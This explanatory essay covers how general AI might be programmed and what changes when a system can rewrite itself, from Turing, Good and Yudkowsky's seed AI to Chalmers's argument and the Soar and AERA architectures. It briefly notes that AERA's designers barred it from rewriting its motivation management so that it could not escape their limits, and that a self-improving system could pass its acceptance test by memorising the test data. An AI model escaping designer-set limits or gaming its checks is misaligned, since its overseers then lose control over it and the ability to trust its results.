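# How to program a general artificial intelligence, and what changes when it can rewrite itself

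## Fixed programs, learning programs and seed AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including ones its designers did not foresee. The idea of programming such a machine is about as old as the electronic computer. People could write the program and keep improving it themselves, or they could write only the first version, called a "seed AI", which understands its own code well enough to rewrite it, becomes more capable by doing so, and uses the added capability on the next rewrite. A seed AI raises problems that ordinary software does not have, because a rewrite may alter the part of the program that evaluates changes.

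A narrowly intelligent chess program can beat every living player but be unable to file a letter. Its programmers could add a filing module, but they would have to step in again for the next unfamiliar problem. A general system has to learn new skills itself. Generality also makes it harder to tell whether a change is an improvement. Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that speed, memory use and number of errors are obvious measures of improvement for a single-purpose algorithm. A change to a general-purpose program may help in one domain and hurt in another. To measure general improvement, he suggests an IQ test adapted for machines, but only as an approximation.

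The rest of the basic vocabulary is easiest to explain with something small, such as a program that sorts mail.

Its *architecture* is its standing parts and how they pass information to each other. One part reads the message, another records where earlier messages went, and a third picks a folder. Rewriting a filing rule doesn't change the architecture, but adding a planner that checks the user's calendar before filing does.

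A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to maximise. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability for each action, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the sorter gains 1 point for junking a junk message, loses 20 for junking a real one, and gets 0 for leaving a message where it is. If a message is junk with probability 0.95, then junking it is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the sorter leaves it alone. Reducing the penalty from 20 to 10 raises that value to 0.45, so the sorter junks the message, even though its ability to recognise junk hasn't changed.

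*Weights* are the numbers inside a neural network that are set by training and store what the network has learned. A language model is a large neural network trained to continue text, and a *scaffold* is the ordinary code around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a work routine. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, calls the scaffold a "harness". Under its definitions, a model counts as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone runs it once. The survey regards edits to the scaffold as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because anyone, including the agent, can open the scaffold and edit it.

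### Four ways to sort mail

The *rule sorter* follows rules its programmers wrote. Mail from the bank goes to Finance, and anything with an "unsubscribe" link goes to Newsletters. The sorter doesn't learn from its mistakes, so it still makes the same ones after ten years.

The *learning sorter* counts how often each word appears in each folder and files new mail by comparing the counts. When the user drags a message out of the junk folder, the counts change. If the user joins a committee that awards prizes, the word "prize" gradually stops being a sign of junk. The sorter's behaviour can change a lot this way, but it is still a *fixed program*, meaning that its code stays as written whatever happens to the data it stores. The fixed code limits what the sorter can learn. If the programmers had it count single words, it will never use word order, however much mail it processes. Training a neural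 network works the same way on a larger scale, changing the weights but not the training procedure.

The *self-tuning sorter* does change its own code, roughly as an optimizing compiler would. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and an optimizing one rearranges those instructions to run faster while giving the same answers. The self-tuning sorter might detect that it spends most of its time scanning attachments, and rewrite that routine. It then puts the same messages in the same folders, but faster. Yampolskiy uses hypothetical figures to illustrate how gains tend to shrink when an optimizer is applied to itself, with perhaps 20% from the first pass, 3% from the second, and nothing after a few more. The faster compiler uses the same optimization techniques as the slower one, so it soon runs out of improvements to make.

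The *redesigning sorter* contains a part that looks for better ways to build the program, and it can redesign that part too. It might first replace the word counts with a method that takes account of word order. It might then change how it searches for improvements, so that instead of trying edits at random, it looks for what the misfiled messages have in common. This second change doesn't directly improve the sorting, but it makes every later search more effective. *Recursive self-improvement* is self-modification in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next.

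The mail example starts to fit less well here, because a program that redesigns its own method of redesign has to know a good deal about programming, which is a much broader skill than filing letters. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy classes the problem as "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as any problem in AI. If he is right, a mail sorter that could do this would be capable of much more than sorting mail.

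### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels, which do not line up one to one with the four sorters.

*Self-modification*, the lowest level, does not improve the program. Its usual purpose is disguise. For example, a virus sent by email scrambles its own code so that the scanner will not recognise it, but its algorithm stays the same. *Self-improvement* covers software that adapts to its users or optimizes its own parameters, including the learning sorter and the self-tuning sorter. Yampolskiy expects such systems to pick the "low-hanging fruit" early and slow down after that. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which, as he puts it, the system "gets better at getting better", is the only level at which a program could replace its original algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so more than once.

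He notes that, strictly, each level is a subset of the one below it, and that he separates them only for convenience. The wider sense of "self-modification", meaning any change that a system makes to its own code, weights or goals, for better or worse, is more useful for comparing real systems. The learning sorter is a borderline case in that sense, because its numbers change only through a routine that the program cannot modify.

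One of his tests for recursion is whether a program has become better at improving itself. Almost any program does better with more memory or a faster processor, but buying more of the same kind of memory does not make it better at improving itself. To pass the test, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. A company that doubles its stock of chips has therefore not started a recursive process by this test, however much its models improve as a result.

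In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement purely theoretical, with no working example. But he also credited the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with concrete algorithms for it going back to 1987, some of which had already solved complex tasks. Whether working examples exist still depends on how strictly one defines the term. Chen and colleagues find that parts of the self-improvement loop are now ordinary engineering, but nearly all the papers in their survey study what they call bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed, external standard. They reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the standard or the machinery of improvement.

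The word "self" is also hard to apply when a program replaces most of its code, then replaces it again, because it is not obvious what has improved. Yampolskiy suggests describing the process instead as one system building a different system that is better at the same goals. The new system is then a *successor* to the old one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises the same question about current AI, and argues that where one draws the boundary of a system affects what one thinks it can do. For a language-model agent, the boundary could enclose the weights, the weights plus the scaffold, or the whole company that trains the model. The last case fits what Yampolskiy calls indirect improvement, in which human scientists and AI tools together build better AI. In direct improvement, the system makes all the modifications itself.

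### From Turing's instruction tables to "seed AI"

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing (1947) described a machine that could rewrite its own program. He was speaking to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer that still existed only as a design. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* page lists the talk as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing asked his audience to suppose that a machine's "instruction tables", as programs were then called, could modify themselves for good reason. After some time the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" and still be producing the desired results, perhaps much more efficiently. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt from a master and then added much more by his own work, and thought one would have to call it intelligent.

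Turing remarked that a machine's ability to alter its own instructions "does not get us very far" towards a machine that learns from experience. Earlier in the lecture he had explained that the ACE would use this ability routinely, for example to get out of a loop. It could compute a quantity equal to 1 once the error was small enough and 0 otherwise, then add that quantity to one of its own instructions, which would alter what the instruction did. A modern programmer would write an "if" statement. Turing also doubted that a machine would build up many tables unaided. People undergo long training and few add much to human knowledge, and he saw no reason to expect more of a computer.

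Turing (1950) guessed that a machine able to pass for a human in typed conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers might finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. As a faster method, he proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that it would be easy to program and could learn the rest. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably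 think of a change to fix it.

The child machine is therefore a learning program, and a human redesigns it. Turing saw that some readers would find even learning paradoxical, since rules that fully describe how a machine will react to anything seemingly can't change. He answered that learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind", which hold temporarily, while the underlying rules stay the same. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

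The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, proposed that a machine could do the experimenter's job. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, often cited as 1965, the volume's copyright year) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, which later writers have disputed. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit.

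Good's definition requires a machine to design machines, but not to edit itself. It sets a very high starting point, because the machine must outdo everyone at every intellectual activity before the process begins. Yampolskiy reports the objection that self-improvement might require greater than human ability to start, in which case it could not be a shortcut to that ability.

A seed AI is supposed to start at a lower level of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an independent writer on AI, claimed the term in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of 24 November 1999 (Yudkowsky, 1999). He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent a way past them. Two days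 later Yudkowsky added that he had published the term more than eight months earlier, and allowed that artificial life researchers might have coined it independently for something else.

The requirement that the program *understand* its code is the hardest part of this definition to meet, since an optimizing compiler can already rewrite itself. Some later definitions omit this requirement. The LessWrong wiki, for instance, defines a seed AI as an AGI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, but does not specify how the program finds its improvements. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (2002), Yudkowsky guessed that only 10% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into making it self-improving, with 80% going into general intelligence and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for having goals that are good for people.

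### Four questions for any self-improving system

The same four questions apply to a 1970s program that edits its own rules of thumb and a 2026 agent that edits its own scaffold, although their code has almost nothing in common.

All of the learning sorter's code stays fixed. For a recursive system, Yampolskiy asks whether some parts, such as the encoded goals or the module that verifies changes, must survive every rewrite. He compares them to the stretches of DNA that related species share almost unchanged. A fixed part can keep the rest of the system stable, but it may also limit the system, as counting single words limits the sorter.

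A self-improving system may be allowed to rewrite any of the following: its stored data, weights, scaffold, learning method, goals, and the standard that defines "better". Two systems can both be called "self-improving" even if they rewrite none of the same things.

The acceptance rule is the test that a proposed change must pass before the system adopts it. Yampolskiy distinguishes two ways of finding improvements. A system can search all possible programs up to some length for one that it can prove is better, which is ideal in theory but far too slow in practice. Or it can build a replacement and test it, as an engineer would. Testing is practical, but a version can pass a test without being better. Suppose the redesigning sorter adopts any version that scores higher on ten thousand old messages. A version that memorises those messages gets a perfect score but may be useless on new ones.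 Chen and colleagues rank such checks from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a system's unaided assessment of itself. They find that the self-improvement researchers have demonstrated tends to be stronger where the check is stronger. However, a strict rule can also block improvements. If two edits help only in combination and each does harm alone, a system that tries one edit at a time and never accepts a worse version, even briefly, will never adopt them.

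Did the system run, how many useful rewrites did it make, and did the gains continue or stop? Several of the most ambitious designs have never been built in full.

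## The argument that general intelligence can be programmed

The main reason to think that people can program a general intelligence is that brains already have it, and brains seem to be physical machines. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Brains produce general intelligence by physical processes.
2. A computer can carry out those processes, or different ones that do the same job.
3. The design is small enough for people to find.
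4. Human designers can plan ahead, which evolution could not do when it produced the brain.

If all four are true, people can probably write such a program eventually. The argument doesn't give a date or a method.

### Brains, machines and programs

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supports the first two premises with what he calls the emulation argument. The brain, like every other organ, appears to consist of parts that interact according to physical laws. A computer can in principle simulate such parts as closely as one likes, so it could simulate a whole brain well enough to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers counts that as human-level AI because, for this argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He can therefore set aside the objection of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that an emulated brain might lack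 a mind, since a machine with no inner life could still design better machines.

Someone could object that the brain isn't purely physical and that something like a soul helps control it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a nonphysical influence on behaviour that no machine could copy. He doesn't think the question is entirely settled.

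The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in 1994) used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against the premise about computers. For any set of axioms and proof rules that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a program could follow, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules are consistent, they can't prove G, so G is true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but a program limited to those rules can't prove it. Lucas and Penrose conclude that the mathematician's mind is not such a program.

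Logicians commonly reply that the reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a program following the rules can prove that too. To show more than the program can, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. If these rules govern her own thinking, mistakes included, it is hard to see how she could know this.

Chalmers replies instead that engineers might be able to build a device that uses the quantum processes Penrose thinks the brain relies on. Penrose holds that no algorithm can reproduce these processes, but he still regards the brain as a mechanical system. This reply defends the possibility of artificial intelligence, but not of *programming* it, at least on an ordinary computer. A seed AI that reads and rewrites its own source code is possible only if the logicians' reply is right.

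Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that nobody can write human skill down as rules. A driver slows for a cyclist who looks unsteady, but she probably couldn't list the signs she noticed, and any list she produced would have exceptions. Chalmers points out that this is an objection to systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Dreyfus allows that the brain may be another kind of machine, such as a network of simple connected units, but an ordinary computer can run a neural network. The code has rules for multiplying and adjusting numbers, not for recognising unsteady cyclists. Dreyfus's argument is therefore strong against writing out knowledge by hand but weak against computation in general. Chalmers also doubts that people will get to AI by writing the whole program from scratch, but he doesn't rule out machine learning, artificial evolution or brain emulation.

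### The size of the design

The human genome gives a rough upper limit on how much of the design people would have to find. It has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome comes to six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is six times Turing's guess of a billion binary digits, but smaller than many video games. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, since it also has to specify the liver and the immune system.

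The genome's size limits the instructions for growing a brain, but an adult mind can contain more information than those instructions. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) puts the human brain at a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is more than 16,000 synapses for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't specify each one, and growth and experience have to determine what it leaves out. A programmer who worked the same way would build something like Turing's child machine.

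The 750 megabytes also leave out the living cell, without which a genome does nothing. The cell already contains the machinery for copying DNA and building proteins, and a program would have to include any part of that machinery that matters to intelligence.

The genome shows that a general intelligence does not need an astronomically long program, but a short program can still be hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key, for example, fits on one line of a page, yet nobody could find one by trying the possibilities.

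### Foresight and luck

Evolution completed the search without intelligence to guide it. Chalmers argues that because people are intelligent, they should in principle be able to complete it much faster.

Yudkowsky explains that foresight lets a human designer add five parts in one upgrade, even if each is useless without the others. Natural selection favours a change only if it is useful straight away. Suppose an eye needed separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene was independently present in 20% of a population. Only one animal in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye, which is too few for natural selection to work on. Complex organs therefore have to evolve in stages, from parts that have already spread for other reasons.

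The designer still has to know which five parts to add. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence consists of many interdependent subsystems, and he blames AI's earlier failures on the search for a single principle behind it. On this view, foresight is an advantage, but designers have to foresee many subsystems and how they depend on each other.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask whether evolution was lucky to produce intelligence. Intelligence may evolve on most planets that have life, or it may take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so the bare fact that humans evolved doesn't obviously favour either possibility.

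The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Your chance of being in the first ten rooms is 100% if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, you also treat your existence as evidence that many people exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and the odds become even once you see it.

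If you accept the Self-Indication Assumption, you should be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because far more observers like you would exist if it were easier. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that you should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on this conclusion, even if all other evidence favoured the opposite one by a trillion trillion to one. They acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

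With self-sampling alone, the details of the evolutionary record matter more. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in distant lineages such as octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved memory and tool use separately, so getting from that ancestor to an animal that uses tools probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Luck could still have played a large part before that ancestor, since nervous systems evolved only once, or after tool use, since no other living species has reached the human level. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve. But the record rules out many specific ways it could have been hard, so it should raise one's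 confidence in human-level AI.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider repeating evolution on a computer. They estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16, and they thought even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's inefficiency, such as selection for better immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. So evolution's success doesn't by itself give engineers a practical method.

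### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking may be a form of computation, but claims to prove that nobody can find the right program in a realistic amount of time by learning from human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of situations paired with what humans do in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, such that

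$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here *s* is a situation described in at most *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of behaviours that a human might show in *s*. For example, if there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The program only has to beat that rate by a margin ε(*n*) that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex, and Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program some of the time.

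The proof uses a problem that is intractable if, as most computer scientists assume, the hardest problems of its class have no fast solution. You receive strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. You have to determine which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. It would beat guessing if and only if a short, efficient program predicted every label, so you would know which case was true. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that only looks human-like.

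Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step where the strings go into the learning method. The proof needs a method that works on *every* distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and it is well known that no fast method can learn all of those. A method that works on human behaviour need not do this, because human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy notes that the same proof would show that a computer can't learn to classify the photographs in the standard ImageNet collection, although neural networks do this well. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

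Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that some things are intractable to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. He thinks a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. A suitable bias can make an otherwise intractable learning problem manageable. Children learn a great deal of human behaviour from examples, and the bias they inherit has to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes.

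Even a repaired proof would cover only programs that learn to behave like people. A program could solve problems across many unrelated domains without learning to behave like a person.

### From human-level AI to AI that improves itself

Chalmers next argues that human-level AI would lead to something much more intelligent. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

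The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. If programmers wrote the first human-level AI, they could probably improve it, as they can almost any program. If they trained it, they could improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer. Brain emulation is less promising, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Human intelligence may be the highest possible, or the highest that humans can create, but Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

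For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers turns Good's argument into a mathematical induction in which each system designs a more intelligent one. This requires a *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This comparison is suggestive, but two people are weak evidence about a long series of machines.

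He also shows that the argument works without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. Programming ability would be enough, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers and that other useful abilities improve as programming ability does.

Yudkowsky expects the feedback to begin below the human level. Most of the human brain evolved before general intelligence existed to help design it, whereas an AI project could start with a primitive but complete mind and immediately use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. Chalmers agrees that the process could in principle start below the human level, but he thinks it isn't obvious that any less intelligent system has the required ability.

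The definition of a human-level AI doesn't imply that it could do what its whole team of makers did. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, observes that chimpanzees will never create a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Most people couldn't create a human-level one either. Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ avoids this problem because the human makers can do the extending. The problem returns at the next step because an AI+, though more intelligent than any one person, may have been created by a company of several thousand people, and it could easily be a worse designer than the company.

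Hall answers that anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a group of them that works like the scientific community, which has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. Copies would also be much cheaper than new scientists. However, copies of one system would share its blind spots, so the group would lack the varied strengths of human scientists. Hall himself wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would improve itself rapidly.

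The AI does have one advantage over its makers, because it starts with their finished work. A new employee can often fix a program that she couldn't have written. A human-level AI could likewise probably make some improvements to its own code, but the proportionality thesis requires much more than that.

### Where the systems of 2026 bear on the argument

The most general AI systems of 2026 are language models, which people trained rather than wrote. They are evidence mainly about whether people can find a design. They write essays and working software though nobody supplied rules for either, as one would expect if Dreyfus's objection applies only to hand-written rules. They also support Chalmers's claim about extendible methods, since developers have repeatedly produced more capable models by improving and enlarging the same kind of training. Van Rooij and colleagues would still call these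 models decoys. They hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, so it is hard to see what performance could change their minds.

Language models don't emulate brains, so they do little to settle the disputes about dualism and Gödel's theorem. They also don't show that intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, because they learn from text written by people, whose intelligence had already evolved.

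There is little evidence on the proportionality thesis. An AI system that helps to build a better one supports only the weaker claim that AI can contribute to AI design. Testing proportionality would require separating the system's contribution from that of the people and extra chips involved, and then checking whether that contribution keeps pace with the systems' intelligence over several generations.

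## Soar and AERA: hand-built architectures

Turing's child machine would have had a simple built-in mechanism and learned everything else. Soar and AERA follow a similar plan, with more elaborate mechanisms that their designers wrote by hand. Soar gains new rules as it runs, but the way it uses them never changes. AERA starts with a small "seed" of code and writes most of its own program, though its designers prevented it from changing some parts.

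### How Soar makes a decision

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s, and its developers still maintain it. Soar is a *cognitive architecture*. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) defines this as the infrastructure that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge, whatever the task. Newell wanted a single theory of the whole mind, and a cognitive architecture is such a theory written as software. Soar's designers assume that they can capture how the mind works without simulating neurons.

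Researchers have built many architectures of this kind. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) finds that Soar has much the same layout as ACT-R, its best-known relative. Both have a working memory for the current situation, long-term memories for skills and facts, and modules for perception and movement. ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour, while Soar is mainly for building capable agents, and people have used it to run robots and computer game characters.

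Soar stores skills as if-then rules. The rules don't act directly. They propose, compare and carry out *operators*, which are actions such as moving a block or looking up a fact. The Soar manual uses the example of three blocks, A, B and C, which start side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One decision cycle goes like this:

1. *Input.* Soar records the positions of the blocks in working memory.
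2. *Elaboration.* Every rule whose conditions hold fires, many of them in parallel. One rule notes which blocks have nothing on top of them. Another proposes moving each clear block onto each other clear block, which gives six possible moves. Further rules can add preferences, for example that one move is better than another.
3. *Selection.* Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure compares the preferences and picks one operator.
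4. *Application.* Rules for the chosen operator update working memory or create a command, for example to a robot arm.
5. *Output.* Soar sends out any commands, and the cycle starts again.

The program in the manual treats all six moves as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. If the programmer deletes the rule that permits a random choice, Soar has no basis for choosing between the moves and reaches an *impasse*. An impasse also arises if no rule proposes an operator, or if Soar selects an operator but has no rule for applying it.

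When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a *substate*, a separate workspace that records what went wrong. The same decision cycle runs inside the substate and can reach further impasses. If the programmer has supplied rules for looking ahead, Soar can try out each move on an imaginary copy of the blocks. Moving B onto C leaves one more move to finish the tower, moving B onto A leaves two, and any of the other four moves leaves three. Soar therefore creates a preference for moving B onto C. This resolves the impasse, and Soar removes the substate.

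### Chunking

Soar then stores the solution as a new rule, a process called *chunking*. It traces the result back to the facts that led to it and were in working memory before the impasse. Those facts become the rule's conditions, with variables in place of the particular blocks. In this example, the rule might amount to "if the goal is X on Y on Z, and all three are clear and on the table, prefer moving Y onto Z". The colour of the blocks played no part in the lookahead, so the rule ignores it. When Soar next faces such a layout, the rule fires during elaboration and there is no impasse.

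*Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* compares chunking to a permanent cache, which saves an answer so that the program needn't work it out again. But a saved answer can be wrong. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that reasoning in a substate may include generalisations from a few cases, and any mistake in them carries over to the new rule. Soar learns whenever a substate returns a result, so in effect it accepts any new rule whose reasoning resolved an impasse.

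Soar writes new rules for itself, which *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes as "effectively updating its source code". Soar's manual also calls the rules a program and distinguishes them from the architecture that runs them. That architecture, written in C and C++, stays the same. According to Laird, learning can't change its modules or the connections between them. Rules also can't read or directly change the statistics that Soar keeps on its own memories, such as how recently it used each one.

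Chunking can speed up later learning, because a rule learned from one lookahead may shorten the next. This is a small step towards recursive self-improvement, but a Soar agent can't replace chunking with a better way of learning.

### How AERA writes its own program

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, leaves more of the programming to the system itself. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues describe it in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). They designed it to control machinery such as robots and power grids in conditions nobody had foreseen, and they thought such a system would need more knowledge than people could write by hand.

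AERA's knowledge consists mostly of *models*, small programs that each link a cause to an effect. Suppose a model links "a hand holding object X moves to place P" to "X is at P". When AERA observes a hand carrying a cube to the edge of a table, it runs the model forwards and predicts that the cube will be there. If its goal is to get the cube to the edge, it runs the model backwards and produces a sub-goal of moving the hand. A second model might add a precondition, such as grabbing the cube first. Chains of models lead from broad goals down to commands, so AERA has no separate planning module.

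AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. It searches its recent inputs for something that happened beforehand and guesses that this was the cause. Many of these guesses will be wrong, so AERA gives each model a score:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions} + 1}$$

The extra 1 limits the influence of new models. A model that has made one prediction, correctly, scores 0.5, while one with 90 correct predictions out of 100 scores 0.89. To judge whether a plan will work, AERA multiplies the scores of the models in the chain, so a plan that depends on three models that each score 0.89 gets about 0.7. AERA never has time to run everything, so it uses these scores and the urgency of its goals to decide what to run first.

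If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA stops using its predictions but keeps checking them, so its reliability can recover. Below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model. If every past prediction counted, a model with thousands of correct predictions would take a long time to fall that far, even if the world had changed, so AERA bases these decisions on a smaller, fixed amount of evidence.

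Nivel and colleagues give the example of learning which bus goes to Reykjavik University. AERA observes that two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, but a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 don't. From the two number 19 buses, it forms the condition "yellow, number 19, any plate". It also keeps more specific conditions that include the plates, and deletes them later if they prove less useful. All four buses were yellow, so AERA has no evidence yet that colour is irrelevant.

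AERA's acceptance rule is very permissive. AERA can add a model without first proving or testing that it is an improvement, because the model starts with little influence and AERA will delete it if it performs badly. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that the method could produce useless changes if the environment is too deceptive.

AERA can't rewrite its *executive*, the code that runs the models and contains the algorithms for building new ones. The designers also prevent it from rewriting how it manages its motivations, because it might then escape the limits they had set. But AERA can lower the priority of a top-level goal when it is short of computing power, which may delay or cancel work towards that goal.

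The executive also records what AERA is doing and supplies these records to it as inputs. AERA can therefore model its own operation the same way it models buses, and use those models to adjust some of the executive's settings. Nivel and colleagues had this self-control working but didn't use it in their experiments.

### Learning to conduct an interview

The experiments used an AERA system called S1. Two people held an interview through a kind of video call in which each saw the other as an animated figure across a virtual table. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones recorded their speech. S1 received this data in real time, then took one person's place and had to continue the interview in the same way.

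In the first experiment, an interviewer asked the other person to move cubes and spheres, with instructions such as "take the cube" and "put it there". S1 observed for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns. It learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture and "it" with the object under discussion. It also learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person.

The second experiment was much harder. The interviewer asked about recycling, with objects such as an aluminium can, a glass bottle and a newspaper on the table. The vocabulary had 100 words, and S1 received no grammar or list of allowed sentences. It observed about 8,000 turns over roughly 20 hours.

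Nivel and colleagues then recorded S1 in each role and found no errors in either experiment. The recordings in the second experiment lasted tens of minutes. S1 put its words in the right order, pointed at the right objects and answered at the right times. In a statistical analysis, the sequences of questions, answers and gestures were similar whether or not S1 took part, though those between two people were somewhat more complex. In one session, the interviewee deliberately gave long answers, which S1 had never observed. S1 predicted that the interview would run over its time limit and interrupted.

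S1 learned a lot from observation without a grammar. However, the two people it observed were developers of the system, and it then talked to one of them. Nivel and colleagues didn't test whether its skills work with other people, but they expect them to, since the developers weren't trained actors and didn't follow a script.

### Criticisms and replies

A conversation about recycling is a narrow test of a general architecture. Nivel and colleagues say they chose interviews for their complexity, and that nothing about how AERA represents knowledge is specific to conversation. This is a good reason to try AERA on other tasks, but success at one kind of task is weak evidence of generality.

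It is also unclear how well AERA scales. The first experiment used about a dozen words and the second used 100, but the observation time was nearly 500 times as long. Nivel and colleagues attribute the increase to the much larger number of possible sentences. Two experiments can't establish a trend, but ordinary conversation uses thousands of words. The researchers thought it was too early to claim that AERA scales, and they hoped to speed it up by having it compile reliable sequences of models into machine code.

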